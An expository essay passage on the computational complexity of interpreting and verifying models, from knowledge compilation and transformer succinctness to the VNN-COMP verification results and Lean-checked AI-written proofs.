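A larger version of a system may be worthwhile if it makes questions about the system faster to answer. Knowledge compilation is the study of this tradeoff. A program spends a long time translating the system into a suitable language once, and can then answer many questions about it quickly.

Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare more than a dozen logical languages in this way. They call language L₁ at least as succinct as language L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every sentence α in L₂ has an equivalent sentence β in L₁ with

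|β| ≤ p(|α|)

where |α| is the size of α. The definition only requires that a short translation exists. Finding it may still take a very long time.

They also list which questions a program can answer in polynomial time in each language. The table gives four of the questions for five of the languages. "No" means that nobody knows a fast method that always works, and one is very unlikely to exist.

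| Language | Does it accept any input? | Does it accept every input? | How many inputs does it accept? | Do two sentences agree on every input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted formulas | no | no | no | no |
| Lists of rules, any one of which is enough for a yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Lists of requirements that must all hold | no | yes | no | no |
| Ordered decision diagrams | yes | yes | yes | yes |
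| Lists of all accepted inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Lists of rules do surprisingly badly on questions a verifier would want to ask, even though the rules are explicit. It is easy to find an input that such a list accepts, because satisfying any one rule is enough. But the rules overlap, so adding up the inputs that each rule covers counts some inputs more than once. And checking that the rules cover everything requires showing that there is no input that satisfies none of them.

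Languages that allow more questions to be answered quickly are generally bulkier. A list of all accepted inputs allows quick answers to every question that Darwiche and Marquis consider, but the list for "most of 21 features are present" has 1,048,576 entries. A bulkier language doesn't always allow more questions to be answered quickly, though. Darwiche and Marquis describe a language that is more succinct than lists of rules and allows quick answers to all the same questions.

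Rule lists have the advantage that people can read and write them. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that suit people from languages that suit fast computation, and find that the most powerful languages for fast computation are unsuitable for people to read or write directly. The best symbols for checking a system may therefore be bad for explaining it, which is a problem for the view that symbols make a system both checkable and explainable.

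Ji and Darwiche use compilation to explain random forests. They illustrate their explanations with a small decision tree that predicts whether a patient is susceptible to a disease. Susan is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight, and the tree predicts that she is susceptible. Her age and blood type are enough to guarantee this prediction, and so are her age and weight. The compiled form combines these into one condition, that she is at least 55 and is either overweight or of blood type A. Other methods can handle more trees but usually compute one explanation at a time. Ji and Darwiche's translation takes more computation, but they can then list all the explanations efficiently.

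### What it means for a model to be more interpretable

Barceló and colleagues turned the same idea into a definition of interpretability. They start from three questions that someone might ask about a decision:

- **Minimum change required:** how few features would have to change to get a different answer? If 13 of the 21 features are true, changing three of them turns the answer to no.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer, whatever the others are? Any 11 of the 13 true features will do.
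- **Counting completions:** if some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? If ten features are true and 11 are unknown, 2,047 of the 2,048 ways do.

For each question, they ask how the time needed to answer it grows with the size of the model. Computer scientists sort problems of this sort into classes:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
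- NP contains the problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution, although finding one might mean searching through exponentially many candidates. A large sudoku is an example.
- coNP contains the problems where a program can quickly check a counterexample, such as whether a property holds for every input.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems where even checking a proposed solution means ruling out exponentially many counterexamples.
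- #P contains the problems of counting solutions, and its hardest members are thought to be harder than anything in the other four classes.

A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most researchers expect that no such method exists.

Under this definition, one kind of model is strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if the question falls in a lower complexity class for the first kind and is hard for a higher class for the second. Barceló and colleagues compare single neurons (perceptrons), multilayer ReLU networks, and decision diagrams that test each feature at most once on any path. They also consider the question of whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.

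| Question | Decision diagrams | Single neurons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every question is easier to answer about a decision diagram than about a multilayer network, as most people already believed. The main reason is that a multilayer network can represent any logical formula, so any question that is hard to answer about formulas is also hard to answer about networks.

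Neither diagrams nor single neurons are easier to explain in every respect. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for an answer is easier with a neuron, because a program can rank the features by how strongly each one supports the answer and take them from the top until the remaining features can no longer change the answer. A diagram has no such ranking, and the problem is NP-complete even for a plain decision tree.

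Counting the inputs that lead to yes can be easier with a diagram than with a neuron. A program works backward from the end of the diagram, finding for each question how many of the remaining possibilities lead to yes. With a neuron, it has to count the sets of weights that add up to at least the threshold, which is hard if the weights are large and irregular. If they are small whole numbers, the program can keep a running total, as the 121-question diagram does, and counting is easy. *OBDD-Based Representation of Interval Graphs* (2013) cites the related result that a neuron with k yes-or-no inputs and whole-number weights no larger than W has an ordered diagram whose size is at most proportional to k²W.

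Under a further assumption about complexity classes, depth also matters, and networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36 when the question is the minimum change required. The result does not establish a difference between 6 layers and 7.

The table ranks media by time relative to the size of the model, so it compares models of the same size rather than models that compute the same function. A question that takes polynomial time on a decision tree is polynomial in the size of the tree, and the tree for "most of 21 features" is tens of thousands of times larger than the neuron that computes the same function. Translating a network into a diagram to get faster answers can therefore take more time than it saves.

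### Hard questions about transparent models

Later work found that some questions are computationally hard to answer even for models that most people consider transparent. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies decision trees, ordered rule lists and unordered rule sets. For a tree, it is easy to find a sufficient reason (a set of feature values that guarantees the output) from which nothing can be removed, although finding the smallest one is hard. For rule lists and rule sets, even the easier task is coNP-hard, because a program has to establish that no combination of values for the remaining features would trigger a rule that changes the output.

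MYCIN could explain its reasoning by printing a rule, which took almost no computation. Telling a physician which of the patient's facts could be ignored was much harder, so rules make only some kinds of explanation easy.

The ranking changes again when the question is about a whole model rather than one decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) consider the smallest set of features that settles the answer for every input. This problem is solvable in polynomial time for decision diagrams but coNP-complete for single neurons, which reverses the ranking for single decisions. One reason is that a model has only one minimal set, whereas a single decision can have very many minimal reasons. For example, if a model checks whether most of 21 features are true, and all of them are, its answer has 352,716 smallest reasons. Anyone given one of these as the explanation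 should be told how many others are equally good.

It can be hard to tell whether a feature with a small weight ever changes a neuron's output. It does so only if some combination of the other weights adds up to just under the threshold, and such a combination is hard to find when there are many large weights.

Similarly, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining just two linear models is enough to make some questions hard to answer. Suppose the features have weights 14, 23, 38, 51 and 60. One model says yes if the total weight of the features present is at least 97, and the other says yes if it is at most 97, so both say yes only if the total is exactly 97. Here 14 + 23 + 60 works, but with hundreds of large weights, no known method can always find such a combination quickly.

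Decision trees combine better. If the number of trees is small and fixed, four of the five questions in the study take polynomial time, although the exponent grows with the number of trees. Tiny trees don't help if there are many of them, as the 21 one-question trees suggest. The paper's practical advice is to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. That suits someone who needs guaranteed answers from a program, but a person who has to read the trees might well prefer the shallow ones.

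### Transformers are exponentially more compact

The models so far take a fixed number of features, whereas a language model takes texts of different lengths. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, therefore compare ways of describing a set of strings. They study a simplified transformer that answers yes or no to a string and in which attention picks out exactly one other position. They compare it with three alternatives:

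- A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another as it reads each symbol.
- Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order, such as "every b comes right after an a".
- A recurrent network is the older kind of neural network, without attention.

For some sets of strings, the smallest logical formula or recurrent network that recognizes the set is exponentially larger than the transformer that does. The smallest automaton is doubly exponentially larger, so if the transformer has size n, the automaton has a size of roughly 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ.

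The proof depends on a small transformer that can check a very long count. In a simplified version, labels with three binary digits can name 2³ = 8 cells, and eight cells that each hold 0 or 1 can form 2⁸ = 256 patterns. A string can list all the patterns in order, with a label beside each cell. To check the list, the transformer compares each cell with its neighbour and with the same cell in the previous pattern. Attention finds that earlier cell by looking for the most recent matching label.

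Longer labels need only a slightly larger transformer, but the list grows very quickly. There are 2³² patterns for five-digit labels, more than four billion, and for ten-digit labels the number of patterns is 309 digits long.

An automaton can't do this with few states. If it has s states and accepts any string, it accepts one with fewer than s symbols, because a string of s or more symbols would take it through some state twice, and the symbols read between those visits could be removed. An automaton that accepts only the enormous list must therefore have more states than the list has symbols. A formula can be exponentially shorter than an automaton, but no more than that, so it must still be exponentially large.

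Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that every transformer of this kind has an equivalent formula that is at most exponentially larger, and that every formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger. A symbolic version therefore always exists, though it can be enormous. This strongly supports the view, at least for this simplified architecture, that the medium affects how large a system must be rather than what it can compute.

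Compactness makes checking harder. To check whether a transformer accepts the same strings as one that rejects everything, we have to determine whether it accepts any string at all. A transformer that can check a long count can also check the record of a computation, in which each pattern is a snapshot of a computer's memory. That transformer accepts some string only if the computation eventually succeeds, and the memory can be exponentially larger than the transformer.

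Deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is therefore EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Mathematicians have proved that these problems have no polynomial-time solution, whereas the results about NP rest on a conjecture. Deciding whether two deterministic automata are equivalent takes only polynomial time.

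If a transformer's attention looks only at earlier positions and picks the earliest match instead of the latest, deciding whether the transformer accepts at least one input falls into a complexity class that researchers believe is easier. Such a transformer can't compare each pattern with the one just before it in the same way.

### Questions that no program can always answer

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that whether a transformer accepts at least one string is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer this question correctly for every transformer, however long it runs. This appears to contradict the EXPSPACE result, because every problem in EXPSPACE is decidable.

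The two results are about different machines. The transformers in the undecidability result calculate with numbers that can take more bits as the text gets longer, so their memory is unlimited. The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. If every number has a fixed number of bits, there are only finitely many values, and the problem becomes decidable. It also becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length, because a program can then try every text.

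Real transformers have both limits, so undecidability doesn't literally apply to them, but they are still hard to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length limit of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts has about 470,000 digits. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem remains very hard in the worst case under either limit. Their results don't cover the more powerful transformers that read back their own output, for which almost every question of this kind is undecidable if the output can go on forever.

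Symbolic programs face an even more general obstacle. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable, a result known as Rice's theorem. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One example is whether a program will ever issue a dangerous command. If a dangerous command is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program issues it exactly when the original program finishes. A checker that could always detect dangerous commands could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

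Rice's theorem applies to Prolog programs too, however readable their clauses are, but not to a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs. If the inputs are limited to a bounded region and the specification consists of linear inequalities, a program can go through every combination of active and inactive units and quickly solve a set of linear inequalities for each one. The search for a counterexample is NP-complete, so it may take far too long, but it always ends. Verification programs use more efficient versions of this search.

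This reverses the strong claim that people can verify symbolic systems but not neural networks. In general, a ReLU network is easier to verify than an arbitrary program. Unlimited memory and running time make checking undecidable, and both programs and transformers can have them.

A defender of symbols can fairly reply that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. People who want a proof about a program write it with the proof in mind. They break it into small parts, state what each part should do, and avoid constructions that are hard to reason about. Proofs about particular programs are still possible under Rice's theorem, which only rules out a single method that works for all programs. People who train networks normally do nothing comparable to make a later proof easier.

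### What worst-case results leave open

The same distinction between all cases and particular ones limits the results about networks. Barceló and colleagues prove that a question about multilayer networks is NP-complete, which means that it is hard to answer for some networks if P and NP differ. Training might produce those networks all the time or never. Barceló and colleagues say that a more useful theory would identify what makes a model hard to interpret in practice.

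Some networks are much easier to rewrite than the worst case. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for extracting a decision tree from a network that implicitly computes one. The method uses the network's internal structure and is faster than the best known ways of learning the tree from examples or from questions about its outputs. So access to the weights can make explanation easier. But the method works only if a suitable tree exists, and nobody has shown that a large language model has one.

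It is also unclear whether trained transformers are as compact as they could be. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct the transformers in their proof by hand to check enormous counts, and they report mixed evidence on whether training produces such solutions. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode these counts, since those might be easier to verify.

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition is the right notion of interpretability, and the 21-feature example shows that it doesn't fully capture what makes a system understandable to people. Most people understand "most of the features are true" at once, because they already know how to count. They would learn very little from reading the 705,431 questions of the equivalent tree, although a program can answer most of Barceló's questions about the tree in time polynomial in its size. A neuron with 21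 irregular weights is just as small as the one with equal weights, but a person might study it for an hour without finding a simpler way to describe what it does.

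## What has been proved about neural networks themselves

Researchers have proved thousands of properties of trained networks with up to 138 million parameters (weights and added constants). This is consistent with the worst-case results, because an NP-complete problem can still be manageable for the networks people train. But most proofs about large networks cover very small sets of inputs, and nobody has proved anything comparable about a modern language model.

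### Bounds and splits

Most verification programs work out limits on what each neuron can output. If the limits are too loose, they divide the problem into cases. Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that this is true, because y is the distance of x from zero, which is at most 1.

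The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct, but it doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the ranges don't record that both neurons have the same input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

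Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

One split was enough because the two neurons are opposites. A larger network might have n inputs, each with its own pair of neurons, and output the sum of all the pairs. Each input then adds 2 to the upper limit before the program splits on it and 1 afterwards. To prove that the output never exceeds n + 0.5, the program has to split on every input. Each split doubles the number of cases, so thirty inputs require more than a billion.

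In a ReLU network, a neuron needs a split only if its sum could be either positive or negative for the inputs in question. If the inputs barely vary, most neurons need no split. This is a large part of why proofs about small regions are easier.

Better limits can replace splits. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of relu(z) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so relu(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

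y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, so the program doesn't need to split, even with thirty inputs. This technique is called linear bound propagation. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer, so programs still have to split sometimes, and it matters which neuron they choose. Davis (2026) made two leading programs consistently faster by having them examine the effects of a split before making it.

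### The VNN-COMP competition

Programs that verify neural networks compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. A program gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. All the programs run on rented computers of equal cost.

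Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The main track had 16 sets of tasks and an extended track had nine. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a program whose current team is at the University of Illinois. It combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples.

It won again in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The main track had grown to 24 sets of tasks, so comparing the two years' totals doesn't measure progress.

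The table gives α,β-CROWN's results in 2026 on six of these sets.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | stability | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | same label for paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | suitable turning advice | 139 | 47 | 186 |
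| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | physical limits roughly respected | 62 | 6 | 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | robustness | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | robustness | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks show how much the methods have improved. When researchers first checked these properties, some took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each.

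VGG-16 was the largest network in both years. Others had up to 68 million parameters, though some had only two or five inputs. The proofs about VGG-16 refute the claim that people can only test neural networks, even when that claim is limited to large networks.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16 but none of the 68 true properties of the drone controller, which has only 275 parameters. It had about 20 minutes per task on average for VGG-16 and less than half a minute for the drone controller. A robustness proof for VGG-16 also covers only pictures that are almost identical to one photograph, while a drone proof must cover whole ranges of positions and speeds.

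### Networks built to be hard or easy to verify

One set of tasks in the competition comes from a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by turning decided neurons into undecided ones. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron then simply outputs z and never needs a split. But the expression

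2 + relu(z − 2) − relu(2 − z)

also always equals z, and both of its neurons are undecided. The function and the medium are the same, so neither of them can account for the extra difficulty. The top two programs still settled all 120 of these tasks, but PyRAT managed only 94.

People can also make networks easier to verify. The textbook discusses theorems showing that a network can be replaced by a very similar one whose robustness can be proved using only simple ranges, but the construction is probably exponential in size.

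A more practical approach is certified training, which rewards a network for being provably robust as well as accurate. It is the closest thing neural networks have to writing a program with its proof in mind, but it reduces accuracy. Ordinary networks correctly label well over 90% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The 2026 competition included CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification. One of them labels 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of all test pictures α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing the colour values by up to 2/255 each does not alter the correct label. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

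### How far to trust the proofs

Verification programs can have bugs, so one set of 100 tasks tests them on networks made from logic puzzles with known answers. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple program, got 14 of these tasks wrong. Even α,β-CROWN had one answer rejected elsewhere in the competition.

For most tasks, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a reported proof counts unless another program finds a valid counterexample. This is a weak safeguard, because at least one entrant, SobolBox, bases some of its "proofs" on sampling, which its developer calls unsound. On the vision transformers, the program ACT is listed as proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have done better, but the tasks' designers had already removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound programs.

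Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the order of operations can affect the result. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. A proof about the exact network therefore may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, at least when an output is very close to the permitted limit.

Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both name the long-term goal of requiring programs to output proofs that a separate program can check. Some researchers already produce such proofs. Until they become standard, "proved" in this competition means that a program reported a proof and nobody found a mistake.

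### Why the figures for software are not comparable

SV-COMP is a similar competition for programs that verify ordinary software. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* describes 36,402 tasks for C programs and 1,731 for Java programs. Some of the C tasks come from Linux device drivers, and 836 come from an Intel security module. SV-COMP names a different winner for each category, including CPAchecker for showing that a program can't reach an error and Symbiotic for memory safety.

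The two success rates don't show which medium is easier to verify, because the properties being checked have almost nothing in common. SV-COMP checks six properties of C programs, including whether a program always finishes, uses memory correctly and avoids numbers too large to store. An ordinary ReLU network would pass most of these checks trivially, because it has no loops or memory management of its own. Network verifiers check properties such as whether the output stays the same when every input changes by 1/255, which hardly anyone needs to know about a device driver.

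The tasks also reflect what the organisers and entrants find interesting. Designers of several VNN-COMP sets removed tasks that a basic method could already solve, and the entrants vote on which sets belong in the main track. Keeping the easy tasks would have raised the success rate without any improvement in the programs. SV-COMP gives an expected answer for every task and runs separate programs to check the evidence that verifiers submit, so its results are more trustworthy than VNN-COMP's.

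A fair comparison would require proving the same property about a program and a network that compute the same function, and neither competition includes such a task.

### Transformers and the gap to language models

The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000 parameters each. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Both are mediocre classifiers, with accuracies of about 60% and 62% on CIFAR-10. Each had 100 tasks, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200, so it proved at least 23 for each. Another set includes larger transformers among networks that generate pictures, but these have only five inputs, and the totals combine their results with those of other designs.

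DeepSeek V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, almost nine million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The gap is wider than this ratio suggests, because the proofs concern a single label for a single picture, while a language model produces hundreds or thousands of tokens and nobody has a specification for most of what people want from it.

In the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP, a language model first turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and the verified network, which has only 4,000 parameters, sorts these vectors into two classes. To define the inputs, researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence and took the smallest box that contained all their vectors. A proof about the box covers those paraphrases, but it doesn't cover paraphrases whose vectors lie outside the box or the language model that produced the vectors. A counterexample can also be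 misleading, because a point in the box might not correspond to any sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that findings about what an attention head does on one input hold for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. It studies BERT-tiny, a language model with only about 4 million parameters. The shape of the neighbourhood matters a lot. When it was a tiny box around each input, the bounds on two heads in the first layer were too loose to tell the heads apart, but the difference was visible when the region was fitted to sets of five paraphrases. The next target is GPT-2, a model from 2019.

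*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests studying transformers indirectly, by relating them to automata and using established automata theory. The automata may be very large, since Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that even a simplified transformer can be doubly exponentially smaller than the equivalent finite automaton. But weighted automata are a different kind of machine, so that result doesn't show whether they would also have to be this large.

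### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

Linear bounds can be computed from a network's arithmetic without knowing what the network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether such knowledge helps. They trained small transformers with one attention layer to output the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Each proof gives a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs.

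Each input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The longest proof consists of running the network on all of them, which gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works.

Researchers who have studied the network can write a shorter proof. They know that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each possible largest number, they can therefore calculate the most attention that the other numbers could draw away and check whether that would change the answer. The number of cases is then roughly proportional to the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power, and further insights shorten the proof again.

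Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding, and that a more faithful understanding gave better bounds. But shortening a proof usually weakened its guarantee, mainly because of what they call structureless errors. A trained network only approximates a simple procedure, and its deviations follow no pattern that a proof could use, so a proof has to allow for the case where they all push in the same harmful direction. A hundred deviations of 0.01 could add up to 1, although they would usually come to about 0.1 if their signs were random. In a deep network these overestimates would compound from layer to layer.

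Later work has stayed with small mathematical tasks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a layer of ReLU neurons by showing that the layer approximates an integral. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Its proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The explanations that earlier papers had given for such networks were not enough on their own to produce a useful guarantee.

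That failure may be the most valuable result, because the explanations had convinced the people who wrote them but left out too much to support a proof. Compact proofs are a strict test of an explanation, even if they never become a practical way to verify large models. So far, explanations have passed this test only on tasks that an ordinary program could do in a line or two.

### Properties that nobody can write down

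An engineer who builds a car's vision system would like to prove, for example, that if the network detects no pedestrian, the image contains none. The proof can't start because, as with Bollig's dogs, nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Pedestrians wear different clothes, and they may be standing in shadow or half hidden behind parked vans.

Researchers prove local robustness instead. They take a picture a with a known label and show that every picture x gets the same label as long as

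|xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, so each of the 3,072 values can go up or down by one step. The number of pictures this covers can have 1,466 digits, while the number of all possible pictures of that size has 7,399. A person could hardly tell the covered pictures apart. If the network misses a pedestrian in an unlabelled photograph, local robustness only means that it will also miss the pedestrian in slightly altered copies.

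Some VNN-COMP tasks use more realistic changes. One set tests whether a classifier keeps its label when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 such properties, but the movements are minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Other sets use a second network to generate the altered pictures or to estimate the distance to the car in a picture. This allows larger and more natural changes, but the guarantee depends on the second network, which nobody has verified.

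It is easy to blame the weights for this. But Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe neural networks with perfectly good specifications. One has five layers of 20 neurons and controls a car's speed. The car in front brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the distance between the two cars must stay at or above

10 + 1.4 × speed

which is 52 at a speed of 30. Another group of networks advises pilots, and two aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. These networks run on weights just as the vision system does. They are easier to specify because their inputs are already distances and speeds.

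People could read the rules of a pedestrian detector written in Prolog, but they still couldn't prove that it finds every pedestrian, because they can't define exactly what counts as one. This looks like a problem with neural networks because people mostly use networks for tasks they can't define.

A rule such as "brake if a pedestrian is within 20 metres" would be easy to verify if the system were given a symbolic list of objects instead of pixels. But something still has to turn the camera image into that list, and, as with Yang's checkpoints, checking the rule doesn't show that the list is right.

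Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want to go much further and prove that advanced AI systems won't cause serious harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They argue that tests can't rule out rare disasters and that people already demand quantified safety from aircraft and nuclear plants. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that nobody can model a human body or a society precisely enough for a proof about the model to hold in the real world, or gather the data such a model would need. Supporters can reply that a cautious model may allow for many possibilities without predicting exactly what will happen, and that guarantees for narrow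 systems alone would be worth having. That reply works well for a cruise controller, where a few equations describe the relevant physics. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that gives medical advice or writes software for strangers, and building the assistant from rules instead of a neural network would not make it more convincing.

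## Checking a system's output with a proof checker

Nobody can yet prove much about a network with hundreds of billions of weights, but for some tasks it is enough to check the network's output. If the network writes a formal proof, a small program can check every step without looking at the weights. The check works the same way whether the network reasoned its way to the proof or guessed it. Mathematicians now rely on such checks for results whose proofs no person has read in full.

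### What Lean checks

Leonardo de Moura began the proof checker Lean at Microsoft in 2013, as a tool for proving that code is correct. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof comes after it. A and B can be any propositions, and h is an assumed proof that both are true. The goal is to prove "B and A". In the proof, `h.2`, the second half of h, proves B, and `h.1`, the first half, proves A. The angle brackets join them into a pair.

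Lean determines what each piece proves and compares the result with the goal. Here the pair proves "B and A", so Lean accepts it. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, which proves "A and B". It compares only the form of the statements, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine with a tape did.

Longer proofs mostly consist of commands that call search programs, which assemble the detailed steps. Neither these programs nor the author has to be reliable, because a part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the kernel as a small section of code. The kernel has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

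An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on `sorry`. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the Lean proof of the theorem produced by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in August 2026 used only Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorry`. A reader therefore has to read the theorem's statement and trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms, but doesn't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

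### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a matrix, or square grid of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, both add up products that take one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that a 13 × 13 matrix already has more than six billion products.

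Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, which gives a shortcut for computing it. For the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows 1, 2 and 0, −2. The determinant is still −2, and now only one of the two products is nonzero. But the permanent has changed from 10 to −2, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer for the permanent.

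Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow states the conjecture precisely in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by adding and multiplying, and it can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials whose minimum circuit size, degree and number of variables all grow no faster than a polynomial. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The permanent is one of the hardest members of VNP, so showing that it is outside VP separates the two classes.

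Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of a large n × n matrix has at least

2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some positive constant c. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. To see why this is more than any polynomial, write n³ as 2^(3 log n). Every polynomial has a fixed multiple of log n in the exponent, but in the new bound the multiple keeps growing. It grows slowly, though. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the bound would be n² for n = 256 and would only reach n³ when n was about 134 million. The best known circuits take roughly 2ⁿ operations, so there is still a huge gap between what people can do and what the proofs rule out.

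The result also limits how compactly a permanent can be rewritten as a determinant. If the entries of the new matrix are simple sums of the original ones, its size must grow faster than any polynomial in n. But the result doesn't settle P versus NP. Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so a task that is hard for algebraic circuits might be easy for ordinary circuits. Hardness results about neural networks that assume P ≠ NP therefore remain conditional.

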